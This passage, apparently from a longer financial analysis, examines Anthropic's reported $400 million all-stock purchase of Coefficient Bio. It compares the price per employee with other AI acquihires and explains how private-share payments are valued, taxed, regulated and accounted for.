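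Unlike Coefficient's price, Statsig's can also be compared with a recent valuation by investors. Fortune (2025) reported that investors had valued Statsig at $1.1 billion that May, the same amount OpenAI later paid, after Statsig broke off talks to sell itself to Datadog, a listed software company. Datadog bought Eppo, a similar business that competed with Statsig, for $220 million, a fifth of what OpenAI paid for Statsig. Neither figure depends on how many people worked at the two companies.

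Anthropic's own purchases would be the best guide to what it usually pays, but no price is public for Bun or Vercept. There is a reported price for Stainless, which Anthropic bought in May 2026. Stainless made software that generates SDKs (software development kits), the packages of code that let other developers connect their programs to a company's service. Anthropic (2026) said that Stainless, founded in 2022, had generated all of Anthropic's official SDKs since its early days. OpenAI and Google were also customers. *Anthropic has acquired the dev tools startup used by OpenAI, Google, and Cloudflare* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed no terms, but that The Information had put the price at more than $300 million during the talks.

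If both figures are right, Anthropic may have paid up to a third more for Coefficient's team and unseen software than for Stainless, a four-year-old company that supplied Anthropic's main competitors. But Stainless' customers weren't worth much to Anthropic as a source of income, since it decided to close the hosted products, including the SDK generator, and let customers keep the code they already had. Part of the price may have been for taking a useful supplier away from OpenAI and Google, a motive that didn't apply to Coefficient.

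OpenAI gave up income in a similar way when it bought TBPN, a daily talk show about technology and business. It announced the purchase on 2 April 2026, the day The Information first reported the Coefficient deal, and Newcomer marveled at the contrast between the two deals. The Financial Times put the price in the "low hundreds of millions," according to Fortune (2026). If that means $200 million to $300 million, OpenAI paid $18 million to $27 million for each of TBPN's 11 people.

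TBPN expected more than $30 million in advertising revenue that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026), so the price was perhaps seven to ten times revenue. TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* reports that TBPN would wind down its advertising, keep its editorial independence, and have its staff help OpenAI with communications and marketing. Because the advertising was ending, the revenue multiple is less useful than usual for valuing the business. OpenAI was mostly buying two popular hosts, their colleagues and their audience, so the deal was more of an acquihire than you would guess from TBPN's revenue.

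Meta's purchase of Manus in December 2025 is the least useful comparison. Manus, based in Singapore but founded in China, had a working agent for tasks such as market research and coding. The price is also uncertain, since *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) gives more than $2 billion and Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* gives $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators then ordered Meta to reverse the deal on security grounds. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported in June that the founders were seeking $1 billion for a buyback, and in August Manus announced that it was separating from Meta. A buyback at that figure would have valued Manus at half the original price or less within six months, but Meta had been ordered to sell and was in a weak position to demand a higher price.

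### License deals and the older acquihires

In July 2025, after OpenAI had tried to buy Windsurf, a startup whose software helps programmers write code with AI, Google hired its chief executive and several key staff. Reuters's *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* (2025) cites a person familiar with the terms, who said Google would pay $2.4 billion in license fees and take no stake. The license was nonexclusive, so Windsurf could still sell the same technology to others. EMARKETER's *Google and Cognition divvy up Windsurf to boost AI coding* says the money paid for the license and "multiple years" of compensation. Cognition, another AI coding startup, took over the rest of Windsurf.

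Temkin (2025), in *More details emerge on how Windsurf's VCs and founders got paid*, reported how the $2.4 billion was divided. Two people familiar with the deal said that investors received $1.2 billion and that the other $1.2 billion was for pay packages, a substantial part of it for the two co-founders. With about 40 people sharing that half, the average package was about $30 million. The full $2.4 billion comes to $60 million per person, which looks very similar to Coefficient's price, but that figure includes the investors' share.

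In *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*, Walker (2025) explains that Google pays the license fee to Windsurf, which passes it on to its shareholders as a dividend. According to Business Reporter, the investors also kept their stakes. Google paid them almost as much as the $1.25 billion at which they had valued the whole company a year earlier, but did not acquire it. Walker argues that companies use this structure to avoid the regulatory review that an acquisition would bring.

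Excluding Dimension's half, Coefficient's price comes to between $20 million and $33 million per person, a range that includes Windsurf's $30 million. The comparison makes Coefficient's deal look slightly better than it was, because Google's packages paid for years of future work, while Coefficient's staff were selling shares they already owned. If they had to stay at Anthropic to keep some of the payment, the two deals were more alike.

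Google was following a pattern from 2024. That March, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million to use its models and hire its staff, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who took over Microsoft's consumer AI work. In August, Google paid the chatbot company Character.AI $2.7 billion and hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Google also hired other staff and got a license to the technology, and some of the money went to investors, so the price was not simply $1.35 billion per founder. The Decoder lists other variations, including Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI and Amazon's deal with the robotics startup Covariant, in which Amazon got a nonexclusive license and hired about a quarter of the workforce. In each of these deals the buyer hired the people it wanted and the company they left continued to exist, whereas Anthropic bought all of Coefficient.

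Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 resembles the Coefficient deal more in this respect, because Google bought the whole of a London research company that had no commercial product. Press reports at the time put the price at $400 million to more than $500 million and the staff at 50 or more, so the price per head was probably no more than about $10 million. At $400 million, Google would have paid the same headline price as Anthropic for at least five times as many people. But Google was buying before the competition for AI researchers had really begun, so the gap mostly reflects how much their price rose over the next 12 years.

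### What else distorts the price per head

Even when the whole price is meant for staff, they may not receive all of it, because those who leave early can forfeit later installments. Suppose Google pays the $1.2 billion in Windsurf packages in four equal yearly installments, and 10% of the remaining staff leave after each of the first three. Google would then pay $300 million × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about $1.03 billion, 14% less than the headline figure. Torch's and Coefficient's prices may include similar conditions.

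Paying in a private company's shares also makes the total uncertain, because it depends on the price assigned to those shares. OpenAI's March 2025 funding round valued it at $300 billion. By the time it bought Statsig that September, Verdict reported, it was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a $500 billion valuation. If OpenAI used the March price, the $1.1 billion in shares it paid for Statsig would have been worth about $1.8 billion at the higher valuation. Reports of the deal don't give the price it used. Coefficient's $400 million is uncertain for the same reason, so a difference of 20% or 30% between two share deals may mean very little.

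The price per head is least reliable for small teams. A seventh person at Coefficient would cut it from $67 million to $57 million, while one extra person at io would lower it by only about $2 million. Hiring ordinary staff also lowers the average, even if the buyer values everyone as before. If Anthropic valued each of the four founders at $90 million and each of their colleagues at $6 million, roughly four years of average stock pay at OpenAI, it would pay $372 million for a team of six ($62 million a head) and $396 million for a team of ten (just under $40 million a head). Four junior employees could therefore account for nearly all the difference between the low and high figures for Coefficient.

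A product with many users can raise the price per employee just as easily, as when Facebook paid $1 billion for Instagram and its 13 employees in 2012.

### Where Coefficient ranks

Coefficient ranks fifth by total price among the eight recent deals, behind io, Windsurf, Manus and Statsig. It would drop to sixth if Anthropic paid more than $400 million for Stainless, which is possible given the reported figure.

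Only five of the eight deals have a usable headcount. Of these, io is clearly the most expensive per person. Coefficient comes second if six people moved and third, behind Windsurf, if seven or more did. TBPN and Torch are well below Coefficient either way. Counting only the money for staff would put Coefficient and Windsurf about level, but the same correction isn't possible for the other three because the accounts of those deals don't show how the owners divided the price.

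Most of these companies are too different from Coefficient for the order to mean much. A fairer ranking would include only tiny teams that had no revenue and were bought with shares. That excludes TBPN because it had revenue, Windsurf because Google paid a license fee, and io because of its size. Only Coefficient and Torch remain, and Torch qualifies only if its app earned little or nothing, which no account confirms. Coefficient ranks first of the two, at $40 million to $67 million per person, compared with $25 million or less for Torch.

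Coefficient's price per person would still be higher than Torch's even if the reported prices were fairly inaccurate. With ten people at Coefficient and four at Torch, the two would be level only if Coefficient's price were as low as $250 million or Torch's as high as $160 million. The founder's "$100m+" doesn't rule out $160 million, though it would be an odd way to describe it. The ranking depends much more on which deals are compared. If the reports Miller cites without naming are right and OpenAI paid partly in cash, Torch drops out too, leaving no deal to compare with Coefficient's. If larger teams are allowed, io is included again and Coefficient ranks second of three. Coefficient's price per person would exceed io's $118 million only if three or fewer people had moved to Anthropic.

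All of these rankings probably make Coefficient look cheaper than it was compared with other acquihires. Buyers rarely disclose the price of a small acquihire, and reporters have more reason to pursue a large one. Bun, Vercept and Orchestra Bio are missing from the rankings because their prices aren't known, and so are many smaller purchases that drew little attention. If most of these cost less per person than Torch, which seems likely, Coefficient was near the top of the market for a team of its size. The deals ranked above it involved a world-famous designer and the leaders of a company that OpenAI had just tried to buy.

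## How does a private company pay with its own shares?

Coefficient's sellers couldn't spend the Anthropic shares they received, and the shares' value depended on terms that neither company has published: the number of shares, the price per share used in the deal, the class of share, and any conditions the staff had to meet to keep theirs. Ranking Coefficient by price per head therefore means counting $400 million in shares as if it were cash.

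### From a dollar price to a number of shares

In most all-stock deals, the two sides agree on a dollar price for the whole company and then adjust it for the company's cash and debts at closing. The adjustment was probably small for Coefficient, because Dimension seems to have invested less than $20 million, so there can't have been much cash left.

They then need a reference price to turn the dollars into shares. A listed buyer can use its average market price over the previous few weeks. A private buyer usually starts from its latest funding round. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a data page from a marketplace for private companies' shares, gives Anthropic's February 2026 price as $259.14 a share. At that price, the sellers would have received

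$400,000,000 ÷ $259.14 ≈ 1.54 million shares

Dividing the $380 billion valuation by the $259.14 share price gives about 1,466 million Anthropic shares. That count is probably fully diluted, meaning it includes shares Anthropic had promised but not yet issued, such as options and unvested staff shares. The sellers' 1.54 million new shares would therefore have given them 1.54 ÷ (1,466 + 1.54), or 0.105%, of Anthropic, which matches the figure from the dollar amounts.

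Sellers want a low reference price because it gets them more shares for the same dollar amount. The table shows what $400 million would have bought at three prices. The percentages are based on February's share count.

| Reference price | Origin | Shares for $400 million | Part of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140.97 | September 2025 funding round | 2.84 million | 0.19% |
| $259.14 | February 2026 funding round | 1.54 million | 0.105% |
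| $350.00 | Hypothetical price for late March 2026 | 1.14 million | 0.078% |

Anthropic had good reason to ask the sellers to value its shares above the February price. Its revenue was growing very quickly, and in late May investors paid $589.01 a share, according to Forge. If the sellers had agreed to $350 a share, they would have received about a quarter fewer shares than at the February price, and Dimension could still have reported $400 million.

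The true price could also have been lower than the reported one if the two sides agreed on it in January, but such an early agreement seems unlikely because Stanton was still publicly recruiting for Coefficient that month. At September's share price of $140.97, 1.54 million shares come to $218 million. If the two sides had agreed on that amount, Dimension could have revalued the shares at the February price and truthfully told its investors that the deal was worth $400 million.

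When weeks or months pass between signing and closing, the buyer and sellers also have to agree in the contract whether the dollar value or the number of shares stays fixed. If the number of shares is fixed, the sellers gain if the buyer's share price rises before closing and lose if it falls. The choice matters less when the buyer is private, because its share price may not change until its next funding round.

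### Common or preferred shares

The February investors bought preferred shares. Forge's data imply that if another company buys Anthropic, a holder can either take back the $259.14 before common shareholders get anything or convert to a common share and take an equal part of the proceeds, but not both. Lawyers call this a non-participating preference. Converting is better if Anthropic sells for a high price, and preferred shares normally become common shares in an IPO anyway, so the preference is valuable only if the company does badly.

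The difference between common and preferred shares would have been large if Anthropic had been sold for $190 billion, half its February valuation. Leaving aside debts and the cost of exercising options, most investors from the latest two rounds would have taken their money back, about $42 billion in all. Holders of the other 1,262 million shares would have split the remaining $148 billion, getting $117 a share. Coefficient's sellers would have got $181 million if they held 1.54 million common shares, and $400 million if they held the same number of the preferred shares issued in February.

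Founders and staff who sell a startup for shares usually get common stock, but Anthropic hasn't said which class it used. If all the sellers got common shares worth 30% less than the preferred price, their $400 million in stock would be worth $280 million. If Dimension negotiated for preferred shares and the staff took common, the total would be $340 million at the same discount.

The best-known estimates for judging whether 30% is realistic come from Gornall and Strebulaev (2019), *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, a study of 135 American "unicorns," private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev took the rights of each class of share from legal filings, then estimated what the whole company must be worth for the newest investors to have paid a fair price. The more protection those investors had, the less the company had to be worth to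 justify their price.

Gornall and Strebulaev found that the post-money valuation was on average 48% above fair value, and at 14 companies it was more than double fair value. Common shares were overvalued by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

Some recent investors in these companies had rights that went well beyond getting their money back. According to Gornall and Strebulaev, 15% of the unicorns guaranteed them a return in an IPO, 24% let them veto an IPO at a low price, and 30% put them ahead of all other investors. Guarantees like these can be expensive for the other shareholders. The payments company Square went public at $9 a share in 2015 after promising one group of investors at least $18.56, and had to give them extra shares worth about $93 million.

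The estimates changed little as the economists revised the study. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported on an early version with 116 companies, 53 of which lost their unicorn status. In a working paper later that year, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) used the full 135 and put the average overvaluation at 50%. But all three versions use the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that its assumptions, such as how much a startup's value swings from year to year, are right. The companies also date from well before the AI boom. Even so, the basic point is hard to dispute. NBER's *Exploring the Intricacies of Venture Capital Valuations* quotes the economists as saying that even "sophisticated insiders" grossly misunderstand these share structures.

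A share overvalued by 56% is worth 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%, of its headline price. At that average, the $400 million in shares paid to Coefficient's sellers would be worth $256 million. A 30% discount is therefore slightly smaller than the 36% that the study's average implies.

For Anthropic in April 2026, though, even 30% was probably too much. The terms Forge lists are mild, with all preferred investors ranked equally and owed one times their money back, although the list doesn't cover IPO guarantees or vetoes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) also gives some direct evidence, describing a plan in February to let employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion before new money. A valuation of $350 billion before new money gives the same price per share as $380 billion after $30 billion of new money.

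The sale went through at a $350 billion valuation, according to a later Bloomberg report cited in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. Investors had wanted to buy $6 billion of shares, but employees sold less because they were keeping shares for the IPO. Employees normally own common shares, so the buyers seem to have paid the full preferred price for common shares. With a listing possibly months away, buyers had little reason to pay much extra for preferred shares' protections, which would soon disappear. The discount on common shares was therefore probably small, although limits on selling them could still reduce their value.

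Common shares can differ in voting rights too. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes Class A shares, which have one vote each, and Class N shares, which have none and are held mainly by business partners. The two classes have the same rights except for voting and conversion. A vote mattered little to an owner of 0.1%, especially since Anthropic planned to give its co-founders 50.1% of the votes at the IPO through a Class F share. But the choice between voting and non-voting shares can affect the sellers' taxes.

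### Who gets the shares, and when

The $200 million estimate for Dimension assumes that it owned half of the startup's shares and options combined. SiliconANGLE describes Dimension as holding half of the stock, which may leave out options that staff hadn't yet exercised. If options made up 10% of the combined total, Dimension's stake would be 45%, or $180 million.

Dimension's part could have been slightly larger if its preferred shares carried a participating preference, which lets an investor take its money back first and then share in the rest. If Dimension had invested $10 million on those terms, it would have received $10 million plus half of the remaining $390 million, for a total of $205 million. The preference makes little difference here because the price was so much larger than the investment.

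Anthropic could have changed the split more by paying less for the company and more to its staff. If it had paid $300 million for Coefficient's shares and given $100 million in new grants to the people joining, Dimension would have received $150 million and the headline price would have stayed the same. Investors often resist this, and Dimension was in a strong position to do so because it owned half of Coefficient.

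Buyers also commonly hold back around a tenth of the price for a year or so, in case the startup has unknown debts or legal problems. In a share deal, an independent agent usually keeps the withheld shares in escrow. A 10% holdback would have kept $40 million of Anthropic shares from the sellers for that period.

The most important condition in an acquihire is usually re-vesting, which requires people to earn some of their deal shares by staying with the buyer. Without it, Coefficient's founders could have taken their shares and left immediately. Re-vesting would normally apply only to the staff's half of the shares.

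Anthropic may not have needed to impose a new condition. Startup founders typically earn their shares over four years, and earn none if they leave within the first year. On that schedule, Coefficient's founders wouldn't have owned any shares outright after eight months, and Anthropic could have applied the old schedule to the new shares. But some founders negotiate clauses that release all their shares as soon as the company is sold. Others get a weaker version, double-trigger acceleration, which releases the shares only if the buyer also dismisses the founder.

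A founder due $40 million of Anthropic shares might get half at closing and earn the rest monthly over four years. If the founder left after 18 months, they would keep $20 million plus 18/48 of the other $20 million, or $27.5 million at the deal price, and forfeit $12.5 million. If Anthropic's shares had doubled by then, the forfeited shares would be worth $25 million. Re-vesting in a fast-growing company's shares can therefore give people a much stronger reason to stay than a cash bonus of the same starting value.

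### When the sellers owe tax

American tax law ordinarily treats a swap of one company's shares for another's as a sale. A founder who paid almost nothing for shares in Coefficient and swapped them for $40 million of Anthropic shares would have a taxable gain of nearly $40 million. Because the founder had held the old shares for less than a year, the top federal income tax rate of 37% would apply, for a bill of about $14.8 million before state tax and a federal surtax on investment income. The founder would owe this in cash and might not be allowed to sell any of the new shares to raise it.

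If a deal qualifies as a reorganization under Section 368 of the tax code, the sellers owe no tax on the shares they receive until they sell them. Their gain is then measured from what they paid for their old shares, which tax lawyers call the basis. If Dimension had invested $10 million and received $200 million in Anthropic shares, its $190 million gain would stay untaxed until it sold. Many investors in venture funds, such as pension funds and endowments, don't pay tax on these gains anyway, so the tax treatment mattered more to the founders.

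The holding period carries over as well. A founder who got shares in Coefficient in August 2025 would pass the one-year mark in August 2026, four months after the swap. The top federal income tax rate on profit from a sale would then fall from 37% to 20%.

The rules for a reorganization depend on how the lawyers build the deal:

- If Anthropic had swapped its shares directly for Coefficient's, it could have paid only in voting shares. Any cash in the price for the shares would have disqualified the deal.
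- If an Anthropic subsidiary had merged into Coefficient, leaving Coefficient as the surviving company, Anthropic would have needed to buy at least 80% of Coefficient with voting shares.
- If Coefficient had merged into Anthropic or one of its subsidiaries, non-voting shares would have been fine, and shares would have needed to make up only about 40% of the price.

Non-voting Class N shares would therefore have ruled out two of these structures. In the others, the buyer can pay a little cash, but the sellers owe tax on it straight away, up to the amount of their gain.

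Acquihires have particular difficulty meeting section 368, because the buyer has to continue the startup's business or use a significant part of its assets in a business. If Anthropic had kept only the people and thrown away their software, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could have argued that the swap was taxable. Coefficient's team joined a group doing related work, so Anthropic could probably have met the test as long as it kept using some of what they had built.

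Tax deferral for the sellers means smaller deductions for the buyer. In a reorganization, Anthropic takes over Coefficient's existing tax basis in its software and other assets, which was presumably very low. If Anthropic had bought the assets in a taxable purchase, it could have deducted most of the price over 15 years.

Re-vesting creates a tax risk for founders who already owned their shares outright. When they swap those shares for ones Anthropic can take back, the tax code treats the new shares as connected to their work. They then have 30 days to file a section 83(b) election to be taxed on the shares immediately instead of when they vest. In Revenue Ruling 2007-49, the IRS accepted that a founder who files has no taxable income at that point, because the old shares are worth as much as the new ones.

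Without the election, any increase in value between the deal and the vesting date counts as wages. If $20 million of re-vesting shares doubled in value, the founder would have $20 million of extra wages taxed at up to 37%. Filing the election could reduce the rate to 20%, saving $3.4 million, and delay the tax until the founder sold. But a founder who files and then leaves early can't deduct the value of the shares Anthropic takes back.

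The founders could also have been working toward the small-business stock exemption in section 1202. Congress made it more generous for shares issued after 4 July 2025, which should include Coefficient's if the company was formally founded in August. Owners can exclude half of their gain after holding the shares for three years, three-quarters after four and all of it after five. The limit is generally $15 million of gain per person for each company, or ten times the person's basis in the shares if that is higher. To qualify, the company must have had gross assets of no more than $75 million when it issued the shares.

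Coefficient's founders had held their shares for eight months, so a taxable sale would have ended their claim to the small-business tax exemption. In a reorganization, however, the small-business status and the original start of the holding period carry over to their Anthropic shares, even though Anthropic itself is far too large to qualify. The exemption covers only the gain that existed at the time of the swap.

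If a founder with no basis received $40 million of Anthropic shares and sold them for $100 million in September 2030, the first $40 million of gain would be eligible for the exemption. The founder could exclude only $15 million of it because of the limit, and would owe tax on the other $85 million of gain. At a 20% rate, the exemption would save $3 million. A junior colleague who received $5 million of shares could exclude all $5 million and pay tax only on later growth.

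Coefficient may not have qualified under Section 1202, which excludes businesses whose principal asset is the reputation or skill of one or more employees. That sounds much like a company bought mainly for its staff. The courts and the IRS have tended to read this exclusion narrowly, and a company developing its own software has a reasonable case for qualifying. The founders' case would be stronger if they argued that Anthropic paid for the company's technology rather than for its team.

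### Issuing and reselling private shares

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company has to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering them, unless an exemption applies. Paying for a startup with shares counts as an offer because the sellers are investing in the buyer. To register the shares, Anthropic would have had to publish much of what goes into an IPO prospectus, which a private company is unlikely to do for a purchase of this size.

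The usual exemption is section 4(a)(2) of the Act, for offers that don't involve the public. Many companies follow the SEC's more detailed Rule 506(b), which sets no limit on the size of the offer. It bars advertising but allows any number of accredited investors, who include large funds and people with a net worth above $1 million excluding their home. Up to 35 non-accredited investors can also take part if they, or an adviser, know enough about finance to judge the risks, but the company has to give them detailed financial information.

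With one large owner and fewer than ten employees, Coefficient would easily have fitted within these limits. A company using Rule 506(b) is supposed to file a public notice, Form D, within 15 days and state on it whether the shares were for a merger or acquisition. None of the press accounts of the deal cites such a notice. Anthropic may have relied on section 4(a)(2) alone, which doesn't require one.

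New share grants to the staff could have come under Rule 701, which covers shares that private companies issue as pay. The rule limits the amount in any 12 months to the largest of $1 million, 15% of the company's assets or 15% of the class of shares, so Anthropic could have stayed well below the limit with a team this small. For larger groups of sellers, California also offers a public hearing at which a state official decides whether a share swap is fair. The hearing can replace SEC registration, but it would have been an odd choice for a deal both companies kept quiet.

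These exemptions cover only Anthropic's issue of the shares, so Coefficient's sellers need their own exemption to resell them. The most common, the SEC's Rule 144, lets ordinary holders of a private company's shares sell after one year, which for these sellers would be around April 2027. The wait falls to six months once the company has been filing public reports for at least 90 days. An IPO in the autumn of 2026 would therefore let them sell sooner, unless they had agreed to a lock-up, a period after an IPO when earlier shareholders may not sell. Before Rule 144 applies, they could sell privately, but only to suitable buyers and within Anthropic's own rules.

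In May 2026, Anthropic warned that any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in it, was void without its board's approval, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Anthropic named eight trading platforms, including Hiive and Forge, and said it wouldn't record unapproved transfers, so a buyer could have paid for shares that the company didn't recognize. Unless the deal contract gave Dimension special permission, it would have needed the board's approval even to hand its shares to its own limited partners.

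These limits make both common and preferred shares worth less to someone who needs cash. They matter more to an employee hoping to buy a house than to a venture fund with years left in its term.

### How Anthropic would record the purchase

Under American accounting standards, Anthropic has to record the shares it issued at their fair value on the closing date, regardless of the dollar figure in the contract. If it issued 1.54 million common shares and an appraiser valued them at 30% below the February price, Anthropic would record $280 million. If the appraiser thought Anthropic had become more valuable since February, the figure could be higher than $400 million.

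Anthropic then has to decide whether it bought a business or a group of assets. If nearly all the value lies in a single asset, such as one software program, or in a group of similar assets, the deal is an asset purchase. Otherwise, a company without sales can still count as a business if it has skilled staff and something for them to develop into a product. Coefficient had both, so it was probably a business, unless its software was worth far more than outsiders could tell.

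When a company buys a business, it records the software and other identifiable assets at fair value and the rest of the price as goodwill. It can't record the staff as a separate asset, so most of what it pays for them is counted as goodwill. A listed company keeps goodwill on its books unless the business loses value. An asset purchase creates no goodwill. The buyer can record the assembled team as an asset and write off its cost over time, but it has to expense unfinished research immediately if the research has no other use.

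If staff forfeit their shares when they leave, the accounting standards treat those shares as pay for future work, even if the contract lists them as part of the purchase price. Anthropic generally has to record such shares as an expense over the period the staff must stay.

Anthropic's accounts could therefore show a purchase price well below $400 million. If the shares were worth the full amount and the staff's $200 million kept vesting on a four-year schedule that had started eight months earlier, 8/48 of the staff's half, or about $33 million, would be for work already done. Anthropic would add that to Dimension's $200 million, record a purchase price of $233 million, and spread the other $167 million over the next 40 months as staff pay. If the staff had already owned their shares outright and Anthropic had put a new condition on half of them, the purchase price would be $300 million.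 A figure well below $400 million in a future Anthropic filing wouldn't necessarily mean the press had the price wrong.

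## Why shares rather than cash, and did the expected IPO matter?

Anthropic could have avoided most of these complications by paying cash. One possible reason for using shares is that Anthropic might soon list them, which would give Coefficient's sellers a market for them. A week before the purchase became public, two news organizations had reported that a listing was possible.

### The reports of March 2026

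On Thursday 26 March, The Information reported that Anthropic's executives were considering an IPO as early as the fourth quarter. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO* (2026), the story relied on unnamed sources. Some bankers expected Anthropic to raise more than $60 billion, but the company could still change its plans or stay private. That evening, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported that the IPO could come as soon as October. Its sources, also unnamed, described early talks with Wall Street banks. The article names Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley as likely contenders for the main roles.

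The two reports appeared on the same day and match so closely that they may well rely on the same few sources. The $60 billion was the bankers' estimate, and it proved too low, even though banks competing to run an IPO have little reason to underestimate. Anthropic listed on 19 November, offering 1,127 million shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026).

Caproasia's *United States AI Research Startup Anthropic Files for United States IPO* (2026) dates the first reports of a 2026 listing to December 2025. Dimension's partners invest in technology companies, so they almost certainly knew about these reports while negotiating. The March reports probably came too late to affect the terms, because the deal seems to have closed by the first days of April. A purchase this large may also have required advance notice to the US antitrust authorities and a wait of up to 30 days.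 If so, the two sides had probably settled on a price by early March.

Some of the coverage mentioned the purchase and a possible IPO together. JBizNews reported the purchase "as the AI startup behind the Claude chatbot eyes a potential IPO." Particle's *Anthropic Reportedly Buys Coefficient Bio in $400 Million All-Stock Deal*, an automated news summary, called it a push into life sciences "ahead of a possible IPO." Both phrases are about timing. The Information's summary of the story by Muppidi and Palazzolo doesn't mention an IPO, and neither does the free part of Newcomer's report. None of these accounts cites anyone who says the IPO plans led to the purchase or to the choice of shares.

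Private AI companies also pay in shares when no IPO is close. OpenAI did so for io in May 2025 and for Statsig that September, with no listing expected that year. Anthropic may therefore have had reasons other than the expected IPO, and economists have proposed several that apply to any buyer.

### Saving cash for computing

Young companies often pay in shares because they need their cash for something else. Anthropic needed its cash for computing power. According to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the company had signed $630 billion in computing contracts by October 2026, 70% of which it couldn't cancel. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

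But $400 million was a small sum for Anthropic. Tully puts its computing costs for the second quarter of 2026 at $5.6 billion, or about $62 million a day, so the price of Coefficient would have covered six and a half days. Anthropic wasn't short of cash. Tully counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after the $65 billion funding round in late May, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion. Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that, among companies that aren't banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more at the end of June.

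Anthropic had less than that in early April. Subtracting the May round from Tully's figure leaves $57 billion, and some of that arrived after the purchase, including perhaps the $10 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, promised upfront later in April. A fair guess is that Anthropic had $40 billion to $60 billion when it bought Coefficient, so paying in cash would have used about 1% of it. Tully also reports that Anthropic took in $3.45 billion more than it spent on operations and equipment in the first half of the year, so day-to-day business wasn't using up its cash.

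Paying in shares also saves less cash than it seems to. Investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares, so Anthropic could have sold them another $400 million worth and paid Coefficient's sellers with the proceeds. At the same share price, existing shareholders would have owned the same percentage of the company either way.

The founders' taxes are a better reason to prefer shares. A founder who received $40 million in cash would have kept $25.2 million after federal income tax at 37%. If the founder had instead received shares in a tax-free swap and waited to sell them until the 20% rate applied, they would have kept $32 million, assuming the share price didn't change. To match that in cash, Anthropic would have had to pay the founder $50.8 million, or 27% more. The saving would be smaller for Dimension, since many of its investors were probably tax-exempt.

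### Keeping the staff

A buyer that mainly wants a company's people has a reason to pay them in something that gains value while they stay. This was probably part of Anthropic's thinking, but it explains at most the staff's half of the payment, because Anthropic could have paid Dimension in cash.

Owning the shares also gives the staff very little extra reason to work hard. If the Coefficient team added $1 billion to Anthropic's $380 billion value, the shares would rise by 0.26%, and a founder holding $40 million of them would gain about $105,000. The same founder would gain $40 million if the rest of Anthropic doubled the share price. At a company this large, share payments retain staff mainly because people who leave forfeit their unvested shares.

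Whether paying in shares helped keep the staff depends on how many shares they still had to earn, which neither company has said. An IPO can make it harder for the buyer to keep them, because once people can sell the shares they already own, some have enough money to leave and start another company.

### Sharing the risk of disappointment

Robert Hansen's *A Theory for the Choice of Exchange Medium in Mergers and Acquisitions* (1987) starts from the fact that sellers usually know more about their company than the buyer does. If a buyer offers $400 million in cash for a startup that could be worth $200 million or $600 million, the owners will accept if they know it is worth $200 million and refuse if they know it is worth $600 million. The buyer therefore tends to overpay for the companies it gets.

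Paying in shares reduces this problem because the sellers then own part of the combined company. Suppose a buyer worth $1 billion pays $400 million in new shares, so that the sellers own 400/1,400, or 28.6%, of the combined company. If the startup turns out to be worth only $200 million, the combined company is worth $1.2 billion and the sellers' shares are worth $343 million, so the sellers bear $57 million of the $200 million shortfall. Compared with cash, the offer is therefore less attractive to owners of a bad startup and more attractive to owners of a good one.

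This effect was almost zero for Coefficient because its sellers received only about 0.105% of Anthropic. If the team had proved worthless, the sellers would have borne about $420,000 of the $400 million loss through their shares, and Anthropic's other shareholders would have borne the rest. Hansen's model predicts that buyers will use shares more often when the target is large compared with the buyer, but Coefficient was small compared with Anthropic.

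Anthropic could have shared the risk by making part of the price depend on results, as drug companies often do when they agree to pay more if a drug passes a trial. None of the press accounts mentions such a condition, although a letter celebrating a sale might not discuss one.

### Paying with shares the buyer thinks are overpriced

*Stock Market Driven Acquisitions*, by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (2003), offers a less flattering reason for paying in shares. In the paper's model, investors sometimes misprice companies, and managers can tell. Managers who think their own shares are overpriced can use them to buy a less overpriced company before the market corrects itself. The standard example is the internet company AOL, which agreed to buy the media group Time Warner with shares in January 2000, near the top of the dot-com boom.

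The gain to Anthropic's existing shareholders, in millions of dollars, can be written as

gain = T − 400v

where T is what Coefficient is worth to Anthropic and v is the true value of each dollar of Anthropic shares. If the shares were worth only half their price, v is 0.5 and the purchase cost $200 million. Anthropic could then have overpaid considerably for the team and still come out ahead.

With hindsight, though, paying in shares cost Anthropic's existing owners much more than paying in cash would have. By late May, Anthropic's share price had risen to $589.01, about 2.3 times its February price. If Anthropic issued 1.54 million shares for Coefficient, those shares were worth $909 million eight weeks after the deal. If it had instead paid $400 million in cash and sold shares in May to replace the money, it would have needed to sell only 0.68 million.

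Even without hindsight, Anthropic's managers had reason to think the February price was low. PYMNTS cites a 4 March report that yearly revenue had passed $19 billion, up from $14 billion at the time of the February round. At the same multiple of revenue, the company would have been worth about $516 billion, or roughly $350 a share. Caproasia lists a report that venture firms offered in April to invest at a valuation of $800 billion, though that may have been after the deal. Unless Anthropic valued its shares in the deal well above the February price, a manager following Shleifer and Vishny's logic would have paid cash.

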